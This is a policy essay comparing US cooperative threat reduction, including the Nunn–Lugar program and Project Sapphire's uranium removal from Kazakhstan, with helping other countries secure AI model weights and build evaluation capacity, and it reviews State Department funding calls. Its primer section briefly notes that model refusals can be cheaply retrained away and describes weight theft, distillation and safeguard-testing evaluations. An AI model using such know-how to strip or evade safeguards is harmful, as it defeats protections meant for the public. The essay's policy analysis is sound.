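# Cooperative threat reduction as a model for helping other countries secure and evaluate AI

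## How cooperative threat reduction worked, and the AI terms needed to compare it

In cooperative threat reduction, one state helps another, with its consent, to secure or eliminate weapons, materials or expertise that endanger both. The United States began it in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and has since used it to scrap missiles, guard uranium, steer weapons scientists into civilian work and equip border posts in several dozen countries. The donor is the state that pays for or supplies the help, and the recipient is the state or institution that receives it. Whether a similar arrangement could help other countries protect artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft and test them for dangerous capabilities depends a good deal on how the original worked, including who asked for help, who paid, who inspected the work and what remained afterwards.

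### A collapsing state and its weapons

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and disabled the "nuclear suitcase" through which he could authorise a launch. The coup failed within days, but Soviet republics then began declaring independence, and the country's long-range nuclear weapons were in four of them: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) covers the next few months almost day by day. In November a group at Harvard's Belfer Center warned that the republics might take control of the roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons on Soviet territory, that someone might seize or use one without authority, or that weapons and materials might leak abroad.

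Soviet officials disagreed about whether they wanted American help. Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister for atomic power, wanted it. Visiting Washington in October, he estimated that new storage for 15,000 surplus warheads would cost $2 billion and urged Congress to fund a $400 million program. At formal talks a month later, Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the defence ministry directorate that guarded the warheads, doubted that his country needed the help. In July 1994 the US embassy in Moscow reported in a cable that staff at two nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute at George Washington University, has posted the cable.

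Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, drafted a bill with Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, but had to withdraw it in mid-November because of opposition to any aid for the Soviet Union. Nunn then recruited Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, and on 21 November Nunn and Ashton Carter of Harvard briefed 16 senators over breakfast. Within a week the Senate voted 86 to 8 for the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, four days after the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

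The Act, often called Nunn–Lugar after its sponsors, let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in fiscal 1992 to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to move and guard them until they were destroyed, and to set up verifiable safeguards against proliferation (the spread of weapons to new countries or groups). It set aside another $100 million for humanitarian aid. The Act provided no new money, so the Pentagon had to take the $400 million from its existing operations and maintenance accounts. It had to do the same the following year.

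The law also made the money conditional on the recipient's conduct. The president first had to certify that the recipient would invest substantially in the destruction, forgo military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, not reuse parts of dismantled nuclear weapons in new ones, help Americans verify the destruction they were paying for, comply with arms control agreements and observe human rights. According to Budjeryn and colleagues, the Pentagon lawyer Jack Beard proposed a way to meet this requirement that December, and the executive branch followed it every year until Congress lifted the requirement under George W. Bush.

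### One project from request to handover

Project Sapphire removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994. It was the first big American operation of its kind in the former Soviet Union. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. This uranium was enriched to 90 percent, which made it usable in weapons, and there was enough for about 20 bombs. It had been at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the eastern town of Ust-Kamenogorsk, since the Soviet navy abandoned the submarine it was meant to fuel.

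In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met the American diplomat Andy Weber in the office of a hunting equipment company. At a second meeting later that day, which the US ambassador, William Courtney, also attended, Mette said that the plant held uranium but did not give the amount or enrichment. Three months later a messenger handed Weber a note giving both. Accounts differ on who made the first move, which each side has some reason to claim. Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022) describes an offer that Kazakhstan's top leaders decided to make and chose to pass on informally. In *Project Sapphire* by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Mette comes with something to sell. The Astana Times' *Secret Kazakh-US Mission to Secure Nuclear Materials Celebrates 20th Anniversary* (2014) has President Nursultan Nazarbayev asking the United States for help, while the US embassy's *Project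 Sapphire* (2024), published in the same newspaper, credits American diplomacy with discovering the material. It seems clear that American experts entered the plant only after Nazarbayev had agreed, in February 1994.

Kassenova writes that the US government took no action for a month after the note arrived, and that some officials would have preferred Russia to take the uranium back and spare them the legal and financial trouble, but Russia did not want it. In March, Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory in Tennessee, took samples, and tests at Oak Ridge confirmed the enrichment.

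A donor's staff cannot simply fly in and start work, because any accident, tax demand or customs search becomes a dispute between governments. The program dealt with this through umbrella agreements, which set general terms once so that each project needed only a shorter implementing agreement beneath them. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), signed in Washington on 17 June 1992 (the initials stand for "safe, secure, dismantlement"), is the best known. It did not bind Kazakhstan, which dealt with Washington separately, but its fourteen articles show what the donor thought it needed:

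- **Liability.** Russia gave up the right to sue the United States, its staff or its contractors over damage to Russian state property or injury to Russian personnel, except in disputes over contracts. If the Americans harmed a third party in the course of their duties, Russia was responsible for the claim.
- **Tax and customs.** The United States and its contractors paid no Russian taxes on the work and could import and export equipment without duties, licences or inspections.
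- **Contracts.** Each side awarded contracts under its own law, so American money went out under American procurement rules.
- **Audit.** American representatives could examine how Russia used anything they had supplied, at the place of use if possible, and could inspect the records for the life of the agreement and three years beyond.
- **Onward transfer.** Russia could not give the goods or training to anyone else, or use them for another purpose, without written American consent.

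The agreement's terms favored the United States. Either side could end it on ninety days' notice, but Russia's duties on liability, tax and onward transfer would continue indefinitely, while American activity depended on Congress providing funds. The implementing agreements could favor the United States even more. One from 1992, on chemical weapons, freed the Pentagon of responsibility for the proper use of what it supplied and for any equipment failure. Russia badly needed the help and accepted these terms in 1992. Twenty years later it refused to extend the agreement without changes, and the agreement expired in June 2013.

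The donor hired a contractor for the practical work. Most of what is known about the Sapphire team comes from the *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, later declassified by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency now in charge of the program. A survey team from the Department of Energy spent four days at the plant in August 1994, and 31 people followed in October. Of these, 25 were technicians from Martin Marietta Energy Systems, a department contractor. The others were a communications technician, a doctor and four staff of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that checked missile destruction under an earlier treaty. They brought their own generators, heaters and food.

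They found about 2,200 kilograms of material in 1,032 containers of every shape: metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods alloyed with beryllium, contaminated graphite. Working twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, they repacked it into 448 shipping containers. Bad weather and mechanical trouble then held up the transport aircraft for several days. The first left on 20 November with half the uranium and the others the next day, flying without a stop to Delaware with three refuelings in the air. (The after-action report counts two aircraft in one paragraph and three in another, and the weight varies too: Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms.)

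Sapphire's result was the triumph people usually describe, but the after-action report is full of complaints. The inspection agency learned the departure date a week ahead and got its funding the day before its people flew. Team members discussed classified matters in the hotel within earshot of foreigners and called home over the local telephone system. The writer thought the team leader had never been ready to run an operation this large. One plant employee, who had already given the Americans false information, took two of them into a building where a container of beryllium and uranium was on fire. The writer credited the technicians with handling every technical problem that came up, but said weak leadership had made them less effective.

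In an ordinary project, the donor's inspectors would now check the finished work on site, and the recipient would become responsible for running the new fence, storage building or laboratory. Sapphire was unusual because the uranium left the country, so the checking took place in Tennessee. There the Department of Energy diluted the uranium into low-enriched fuel for civilian reactors under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear material. Kassenova reports that Kazakhstan received equipment for guarding and accounting for the material still at Ulba, patrol vehicles and computers for the country's nuclear centre, and medical aid for the plant and for the region around the Soviet test site. The State Department also reimbursed the plant for the uranium. RFE/RL puts the payment in the tens of millions of dollars but says no one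 has ever confirmed the figure.

Since 1994, the two governments have together removed or diluted another 210 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Kassenova traces decades of cooperation on nuclear and biological security to the success of that first operation. Kazakh officials afterwards told the Americans about spent fuel containing tons of plutonium and about unprotected collections of disease samples.

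### The kinds of work, and what they added up to

The program's first task was destroying weapons. It paid for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines and blowing up silos in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and it helped build a plant at Shchuch'ye, in Russia, for destroying chemical weapons. According to a widely repeated tally, 537 intercontinental missiles, 459 silos, 496 submarine-launched missiles, 27 nuclear submarines and 128 bombers were eliminated. This tally covers only the means of delivering warheads. The warheads went to Russia, which dismantled them, and by 1997 no strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan.

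The United States and Russia also worked together for over twenty years to prevent the theft of warheads and bomb-usable material that were not going to be destroyed. Budjeryn and colleagues count work at nearly 150 Russian sites and in dozens of other countries before Moscow stopped approving new projects at the end of 2014. A separate purchase deal turned 500 metric tons of Russian bomb-grade uranium into reactor fuel, which for years supplied about a tenth of American electricity. The program also gave grants and civilian projects, mostly through science centers set up for the purpose, to scientists who might otherwise have sold what they knew. To strengthen borders and laboratories, it provided radiation detectors, training for customs officers, locks and procedures for collections of dangerous pathogens, and systems for spotting disease outbreaks.

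The balance between these has shifted a long way. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, a November 2015 briefing for members of Congress, put biological work at nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon program's budget request for 2016. It also gave yearly spending by all US departments on such programs worldwide: around $1.65 billion in fiscal 2013, $1.59 billion in 2014 and $1.25 billion in 2015. For 2016 it listed two different total requests, $1.4 billion and nearly $1.67 billion. The total presumably depends on which agencies' programs one counts, so any sum for the whole period is uncertain for the same reason. For the former Soviet states alone, the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* put the 2012 figure at about $1 billion, roughly half of it for the Pentagon and most of the rest for the Department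 of Energy.

How much this improved safety is harder to say. START, the arms control treaty that the two superpowers signed in July 1991, already obliged Moscow to give up many of its missiles, so the tally shows what American money helped to scrap but not how much would have stayed in silos without it. Missiles can at least be counted, whereas deterred smuggling is harder to measure. In *Reforming Nonproliferation Programming*, a speech he gave as the State Department official in charge of this work, Ford (2018) imagined a border crossing that has new scanners and American-trained guards but where no smuggler turns up. He asked whether the guards had deterred a catastrophe or there had never been much smuggling there. He thought that one could still measure whether the guards had become better at their jobs, but admitted that his department's method for doing so needed work.

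### Beyond the former Soviet Union

Congress was slow to let the program work outside the former Soviet Union. In 2002 the Senate approved an amendment by Senator Lugar to allow $50 million for urgent cases elsewhere, but the House had it removed. Congress allowed such spending the following year, and the money soon helped destroy a stock of chemical weapons in Albania. By 2013 the Pentagon was doing about as much of this work outside the former Soviet Union as inside it. In early 2026 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency listed 35 active partner countries, including Algeria and Vietnam, with three more planned and seven closed. The closed programs include those in Russia and in China, where the work concerned a nuclear security training centre in Beijing.

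The name now covers both the Defense Department's own program and the wider effort across the US government, a distinction drawn in the National Academies' *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. DTRA runs the Defense Department program, which has five branches for biological threats, trafficking, nuclear security, chemical weapons and delivery systems. In the Department of Energy, the work belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The State Department, which Ford said was spending about $250 million a year in 2018, concentrates on export controls, border security and scientists. The Department of Homeland Security has had a smaller part. The agencies still work together, and in August NNSA (2026) announced that it and DTRA had removed a radioactive cobalt source from a facility in Guatemala. But their political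 support seems weaker than it was. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) notes proposed cuts to NNSA's nonproliferation budget and staff, and *U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine* (Koblentz 2026) reports that the administration announced in January that it would leave the science center in Kyiv.

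### Weights, open models and evaluation

An AI model that answers questions or writes software is a file of numbers called weights. When a user types a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them together with the weights in a fixed pattern to predict the next fragment of text, called a token. It appends the token and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

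Nobody writes the weights by hand. A developer starts with random ones and has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts every weight accordingly:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

This process, repeated over trillions of tokens, is called training. A later, much shorter round teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, like everything else the model learns, so someone who has the weights file can remove it with more training, often for little money.

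Training a model takes far more computation than running it. As a rule of thumb, training a model of the simplest design takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and running it takes about two per weight for each token of output. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as producing 45 trillion tokens of output. At two bytes per weight, the finished file is 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Running the model takes at least ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, because the weights have to sit in the chips' memory. A university or medium-sized company could easily afford those chips but not the training.

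Developers handle the finished file in two ways. With a closed model, they keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, they publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own machines, study it and retrain it, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The training data and code for open-weight models are often not public. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and any particular model keeps that label for only a matter of months.

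Theft of weights means copying a closed model's file without permission. An outsider might break in over the network or with a stolen password, and an employee with access might carry a copy out. Developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival asks a closed model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gets some of the closed model's abilities this way without obtaining its weights.

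An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators might ask the model questions that only a trained virologist could answer, or give it a practice computer network and see how far it can break in. To test behaviour, they might watch whether a model working on a long task stays within its permissions. To test safeguards, they try to trick the model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails may only have been given poor instructions or tools, and a team with more skill or time might get a better result. A team that can only send requests to the model also learns less than one that can switch off its safeguards or retrain its weights.

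Developers evaluate their own models, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes to run independent evaluations. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute, part of the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. Both test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. Most countries have no such institute, and few have people who could staff one. AI safety capacity building is help that leaves another country better able to protect AI models, test them and respond to their failures.

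## The case for applying the model to AI, and what has been tried

The argument for helping other countries with AI safety in the way the United States helped with loose Soviet weapons has six premises:

1. Some of the danger to the donor sits in another country.
2. Whoever holds it wants help and lacks the means to deal with it alone.
3. The holder can secure it where it sits, without giving it up.
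4. The donor can engage the people who understand it.
5. The help does not itself spread the danger.
6. The donor can check the results, and they last.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. Guarding a dangerous technology and engaging the people who understand it are partly substitutes, since a donor that cannot get into a laboratory may still be able to work with its scientists. But a donor has no reason to pay unless something abroad endangers it, and it cannot help a holder that does not want help. Help that spreads the danger is worse than no help, and a donor that cannot check its results may never find out that it has done so.

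### Each premise at its strongest

Distance protects a donor country less from a stolen AI model than from a stolen warhead. A warhead has to be transported, which gives guards and customs officers with radiation detectors a chance to stop it. Someone who copies a capable model from a company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could use it to break into American computers the same evening. Harm can also cross borders without any theft. If a developer abroad sells access to a model without noticing that it can help a beginner make a pathogen, the resulting outbreak could spread to other countries. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore benefit from better AI security and testing in other countries.

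The holder of a model also has a reason of its own to want help, because theft costs it money. What it lacks is a reason to spend as much on security as everyone else would like. Suppose, with invented figures, that an upgrade would cost a developer $5 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If losing the model would cost the developer $100 million, the upgrade saves it 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million, in an average year, and it will not buy. If the theft would also do $1 billion of damage in the donor's country, the same upgrade is worth $20 million a year to the donor, which need only cover the missing $3 million. In general, the donor's money does some good when

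benefit to holder < cost of upgrade < benefit to holder + benefit to donor

This range excludes rich developers that would have bought the upgrade anyway, and upgrades that cost more than they save everyone. It probably includes many start-ups and university laboratories. It might also include a government setting up its first AI safety institute, which has to recruit from the same small pool as companies that pay far more.

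Securing a model in place looks feasible because a closed model is a file on servers that its developer controls. Those servers are in guarded buildings, and their specialised chips offer another point of control. A donor can help the developer reduce the number of employees who can copy the file, monitor for unusual outgoing network traffic and vet new staff. The developer keeps the model and can still sell access to it, so it gives up much less than Kazakhstan did when its uranium was flown to Delaware.

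Training a frontier model takes skills that are still fairly rare, and many of the people who have them publish together and move between the same employers. A donor could reach them through grants, visiting posts and joint testing projects, much as American officials reached Soviet weapons scientists through the science centers. AI researchers are not going months without pay, as Soviet scientists were, so the donor would need to offer something other than a salary, such as computing power or early access to models. Researchers who had tested a model together would also know whom to contact when a model caused problems.

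The argument that countries can help each other secure AI without spreading dangerous capabilities is that most security work reveals little about them. Building a fence around a uranium store does not show anyone how to make a bomb, and fitting a warhead with a coded lock (a permissive action link) does not make its explosion bigger. Similarly, logging file access or patching a server does not make an AI model more capable. For evaluations, a donor can share its conclusions about a model while withholding the most sensitive test questions.

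Results may be easier to check for AI than for some earlier threat reduction work. The donor can hire a team to try to steal a dummy file before a security upgrade and again a year after it. It can also give a new institute a model that the donor's evaluators have already tested, then compare the findings. Ford had no test this good for his hypothetical border post. Whether the results last depends mainly on who pays the staff once the donor leaves, and Kazakhstan after Project Sapphire is an encouraging precedent.

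### Arms control, export controls and development aid

Other policies can serve the same ends, and one office may use several of them. They differ in who does what for whom.

In arms control, states accept limits on themselves, usually in exchange for similar limits on others, as when START capped both American and Soviet missiles. Through cooperative threat reduction, the United States then paid for some of the dismantling that START required, without having to offer a further concession for each silo destroyed. In AI, an agreement between two governments not to train models above a certain size would be arms control, while paying for another country's laboratory to guard the models it already has would be threat reduction. The two governments could cooperate on guarding those models even if they disagreed about how powerful AI should be allowed to become.

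With export controls, a state stops its own companies from selling something to another country, which has no say. The U.S. State Department's Office of Cooperative Threat Reduction treated this as separate from its own work in *Global Engagements to Counter the Misuse of Advanced and Emerging Technologies*, a call for proposals that closed in January 2024. The office said it did not focus on technologies already on export control lists or covered by arrangements such as the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. The two kinds of work still overlap, because when the office trains a foreign company to turn away Chinese investors, it achieves some of the effect of an export control through persuasion.

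Development aid is meant to improve life in the recipient country, so donors direct it mainly to poor countries. Threat reduction donors work wherever they see a danger to themselves, which is why the office's priority list in the same call included Switzerland and Japan as well as Ethiopia and Tajikistan. There is almost no legal difference between the two, because the State Department funds threat reduction with foreign assistance money.

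A program's name is also an unreliable guide to whether it helps countries secure or evaluate AI. The U.S. Department of State's economic office offered about $50 million for the *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, with applications due on 20 August 2026. Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. The project would fund a system to track cargo and clear it through customs faster, starting in Panama. AI programs would score customs data and examine X-ray images of shipments. This may be useful, but it would not help anyone guard or test an AI model.

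### Nuclear precedents and a missing proposal

People who draw on nuclear history in debates about AI usually think of inspectors. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A few weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of the idea. In June 2023 Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, wrote that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. The same month, the nonproliferation specialist Ian Stewart questioned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whether the agency was the best model to copy.

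An international inspectorate needs a treaty, states willing to admit inspectors, and something for the inspectors to count. Cooperative threat reduction can start with a single willing recipient, so doubts about whether governments would ever agree on an AI treaty mostly don't apply to it. Counting is still nearly as much of a concern, because a donor that pays to secure a model would also want to know how many copies there are.

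Hardly anyone seems to have explicitly proposed a "Nunn–Lugar for AI", and a detailed proposal with a budget, an agency to run it and a list of recipients is even harder to find. One reason may be that AI has had no emergency like the Soviet collapse. Another may be that the foreign developers closest to the frontier are mostly Chinese companies, which have their own money and work in a country that Washington regards as its main rival. Two offices in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau have come closest to testing the idea, by inviting organisations to bid for grants. The invitations show fairly precisely what officials wanted to fund, but do not prove that any of the work was funded.

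### A pilot at a foreign AI developer

One of the two offices, the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, takes on urgent or awkward disarmament jobs that no other part of the government can do. In October 2022 it offered $250,000 for an assessment of the security risks of advanced AI research, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), an entry in a commercial database of government grants. The assessment was to cover attacks and accidents, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Bidding closed on 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The result was probably the report that the American firm Gladstone AI wrote for the department and published in March 2024, since the sum and the dates match.

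The following month the fund offered $2 million for a project much closer to the old program. The U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* justified the funding by the danger that AI systems could be lost, stolen or diverted and used to make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. The fund asked for two activities. The first was to bring together American counterproliferation officials, security staff from AI companies around the world and outside specialists, have them agree on good practice, and run workshops to spread it. The second was to install and test physical and digital security measures at an AI developer outside the United States, such as programs to catch disloyal employees, limits on which systems staff could access, and checks on who the developer's customers were.

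Bidders were unsure what this meant. In its *Response to Questions on NDF Funding Opportunity*, the U.S. Department of State explained that it mainly wanted traditional cybersecurity. Work on the guardrails that stop a model from giving harmful answers was not the main purpose, though bidders could add less conventional approaches as a supplement. Bidders would choose the developer, which could be a private company, a government body or an open-source project, based on which AI systems would pose the greatest weapons risk if left unsecured. Including open-source projects in a program against theft is odd, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. The department may have been thinking of things these developers do not publish, such as unreleased models.

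Apart from its size, this pilot fits well with the premise that whoever holds something dangerous can secure it in place. A donor pays, a foreign institution keeps its property, and somebody tests the new defences. But in the Soviet work of the 1990s, governments signed umbrella agreements and then sent in contractors, whereas here the bidder would choose the developer and presumably have to persuade it to take part. The budget was also only $2 million, while Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year of Nunn–Lugar, before adjusting for inflation. Spread over workshops and a pilot lasting 12 to 18 months, $2 million might pay for a few security engineers and some equipment. That could be enough to learn what goes wrong at a small company, but it would not protect a large one against a determined state.

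It is unclear whether the U.S. Department of State awarded the money, to whom, and with what result. The department planned to tell bidders which concepts it liked within about 90 days of the May 2024 deadline, and to take full applications a month later. On that timetable, a pilot would probably have finished by the middle of 2026. HigherGov lists one expected grant. Even if the department awarded it, the winner might have run only the workshops and never entered a developer's server room, because the department had told bidders they could propose either activity without the other.

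The same fund has also twice advertised $4 million for work on AI models that design molecules. A program that searches for new medicines can also find new poisons, some about as potent as nerve agents. The first version, the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, closed in November 2024 and allowed for up to three awards. It covered technical evaluations of the models, new safeguards, and exercises with foreign scientists and companies, and suggested a dozen countries, including India, Israel and the United Kingdom. The department reissued it in 2026 with a deadline of 21 July, two to five awards and a list of 18 countries, now including Saudi Arabia and Poland. The reissue replaced a requirement to build on AI principles agreed by the G7 and the OECD with one to ensure that the work would "protect national security".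 The fund also wanted safeguards that would still hold on open-weight models, which is much harder because users can retrain them. Only American organisations could apply, though the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirmed that they could pass money to foreign partners. The legal authority was the FREEDOM Support Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to help the former Soviet republics. It is unclear from the reissue whether the first round produced any awards.

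### From AI safety to keeping AI from China

The Office of Cooperative Threat Reduction has had far more money to offer, most of it for work unrelated to AI. In the January 2024 call, the U.S. Department of State offered about $25 million for roughly 30 projects to protect emerging technologies, and it listed AI alongside biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors and several others. Even then, before the second Trump administration, the department described the threat as mainly China, which it said was acquiring foreign research for military use through company takeovers, joint ventures, academic partnerships and espionage.

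The same document lists the countries that the law bars the office from helping: Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria. This restriction matters more to the analogy with the 1990s than anything else in the funding calls. Nunn–Lugar money went to America's former chief adversary because the weapons were there, but the office could not pay for even a door lock at DeepSeek or Alibaba if the company asked. Unless Congress changes the law, an American program of this kind can help only willing, friendlier countries and will leave out China, which may be the largest holder of the systems that need securing.

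The U.S. Department of State made "AI Safety and Security" the last of nine objectives in its funding call *Build Partner Capabilities to Protect Critical Advanced and Emerging Technologies*, which closed on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. The department offered up to $30 million, across all technologies, for about five awards. Under the AI objective, it proposed to work with countries leading in AI research on developing and using the technology safely. It named 22 countries where it saw people worth reaching, including Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Vietnam.

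The activities under that heading were more modest than it suggested. The office proposed adding security lessons to AI training courses, warning developers about building on foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers adapt) they had no reason to trust, and giving them tools to check whether an investor had military ties. It also wanted to teach researchers how foreign states might exploit their talent, and to use AI for nonproliferation work. The office did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities, and its proposals would have been of little direct use to a government that hoped to build an AI safety institute.

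Six months later the office rewrote the item in the U.S. Department of State's *Preventing U.S. Adversaries' Access to Critical Technologies*, which closed on 30 July 2025 and again offered $30 million. The new AI objective was to stop adversaries from developing and using AI to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance. Much of the text beneath it stayed the same, including the security lessons and the warnings about foundation models. The office added American alternatives to AI courses run by organisations linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and listed the adoption of American-promoted AI standards as one of its desired outcomes. It also cut its list of countries for AI work to 18, dropping South Africa, Argentina and four others and adding Germany and Japan.

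Under this call, the office expected bidders to spend the grants on event logistics, catering, interpreters and travel. The grants could also cover security equipment, but each award was capped at $1 million. The office expected to make ten awards, so it is hard to see how it would have spent the full $30 million. American money bought machinery to cut up bombers in the 1990s, but these grants would mostly have funded workshops, which can teach a company how to improve its security but leave it to pay for the equipment.

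By February 2026 the office was combining all its work into a single funding call. The U.S. Department of State's *CTR Non-Proliferation Programing* offered about $110 million for about 50 awards, with applications due on 6 March. It justified protecting AI and other technologies by citing two Trump administration policies, the America First Investment Policy and America's AI Action Plan, and the need to stop the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting American intellectual property. Its twelve lines of effort ranged from countering Russian chemical weapons and Iranian drones to helping American companies sell small nuclear reactors, and AI safety no longer had its own objective.

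Most of what remained for AI came under the ninth line, on critical technologies. The office would pay for training and security assessments at foreign universities and companies to prevent the theft of AI research, and it allowed for security grants and purchases of hardware or software. It also wanted to help data centers around the world that use advanced American AI chips to vet their staff, guard against insiders and improve their physical security. A program to protect model weights would need to give this sort of help, but the stated purpose here was to stop illicit acquisition of the chips. A guard watching for stolen chips will not necessarily notice an employee copying a file. Elsewhere in the call, AI appeared as a tool, for instance to check countries' compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

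The change of purpose could make recipients harder to find. When Kazakhstan gave up its uranium, both governments could see that leaving it at Ulba endangered them. A company in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates that sells to both superpowers may not see Chinese investment as a danger, and may suspect that Washington mostly wants to keep it away from a competitor. The U.S. Department of State described many of the organisations it hoped to reach as unaware that their technology had military uses. They may come to want the help, but the starting point is weaker than in Kazakhstan, where an American diplomat was handed a note about the uranium.

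The title of the seventh line of effort referred to denying adversaries access to "Sensitive Nuclear, Missile, and Advanced Technical Expertise" for weapons of mass destruction. Beneath it, the office had left only a notice that it no longer expected to have the money and that nobody should apply. The line was not specifically about AI, but this is still a loss because expert engagement was one of the main tools of the original program. Some related work survived under the ninth line, where universities could learn to vet scholars and spot recruitment schemes run by rival states. Such training may keep knowledge from leaving, but it does not offer scientists civilian research, as the old science centers did.

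The office has paid for an independent evaluation every year since 2012, and in its 2026 call it sought evaluators for the next two. It barred anyone currently running its projects from applying. The evaluators would read reports from each event, interview staff and contractors, look for public evidence that partner countries had acted, and contact some participants at least six months later to ask whether they were using what they had learned. To gauge how capable the partner countries had become, though, the office planned to survey its own program officers, its main contractors and other American officials. The evaluators were not asked to test whether a company or laboratory had become harder to steal from. Their report on 2026 is due early in 2027.

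## Which countries would give help and which would need it

In 1991 the danger, the shortage of money and the wish for help were all in the collapsing Soviet Union, so the first two premises held almost automatically. With AI, the danger is mostly in the countries that have the money. The most capable models belong to a few American companies, and their nearest competitors are mostly Chinese. Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, or 61 percent of all venture capital worldwide, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). A few companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in Paris, train their own large models, and some states host foreign-owned data centers. Most countries only use AI that others have built.

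### Four kinds of recipient

The United Nations has a way of sorting countries by their need for AI assistance, but it suits a development agency better than a threat reduction program. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), by Secretary-General António Guterres, describes five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have few experts, little computing power and unreliable electricity, while those in tier 4 train their own large models. Guterres proposed spending first on tiers 0 and 1. A donor worried about theft would start with the highest tiers, because countries in tier 0 have no models worth stealing.

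For threat reduction, it makes more sense to ask what a country has that could endanger others and what stops it from dealing with the danger alone. The country may lack money, skill, a motive to accept help, or the access needed to examine and control the models.

| Recipient | Example | What it holds | What it mainly lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of foreign-owned data centers | United Arab Emirates | Servers that may contain another country's weights | Access |
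| Ally with its own developer | France | Models somewhat behind the frontier | Skill, and sometimes motive |
| Country that only uses AI | Barbados | Little that endangers a donor | Money, skill and access |
| Rival with frontier models | China | Highly capable models | Motive |

The case for help is easiest to make for countries that host foreign companies' AI models. If an American company runs its model from a data center in the Gulf, a copy of the weights is within reach of local staff and of the host country's enemies. Iranian strikes took down two of Amazon's three data centers in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted banking and payments, according to Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (Center for a New American Security, 2026). But the Emirates have plenty of money and run their own AI aid program for Africa. They lack access to the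 servers, which the foreign owner controls and has its own reasons to guard. A donor could still help with jobs that fall to the host's government, such as background checks on local staff.

An ally with its own AI developer can also pay for that developer's security. France does not need American money to protect Mistral, though Mistral has to compete for security engineers with companies many times its size. A donor could more usefully offer methods for testing models and warnings about particular attackers. Mistral might still hesitate, because it sells itself partly as a European alternative to American suppliers, and customers who chose it for that reason may not like to hear that an American team has examined its servers.

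Countries that only use AI most resemble the Soviet republics in their need for help. Guterres reported that in 2024, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. But these countries hold little that could hurt a donor, so the first premise is weak for them. Not all of them are poor. Australia has money and skilled people but no frontier developer, and in 2026 it turned out to know very little about what foreign models were doing on its government's websites.

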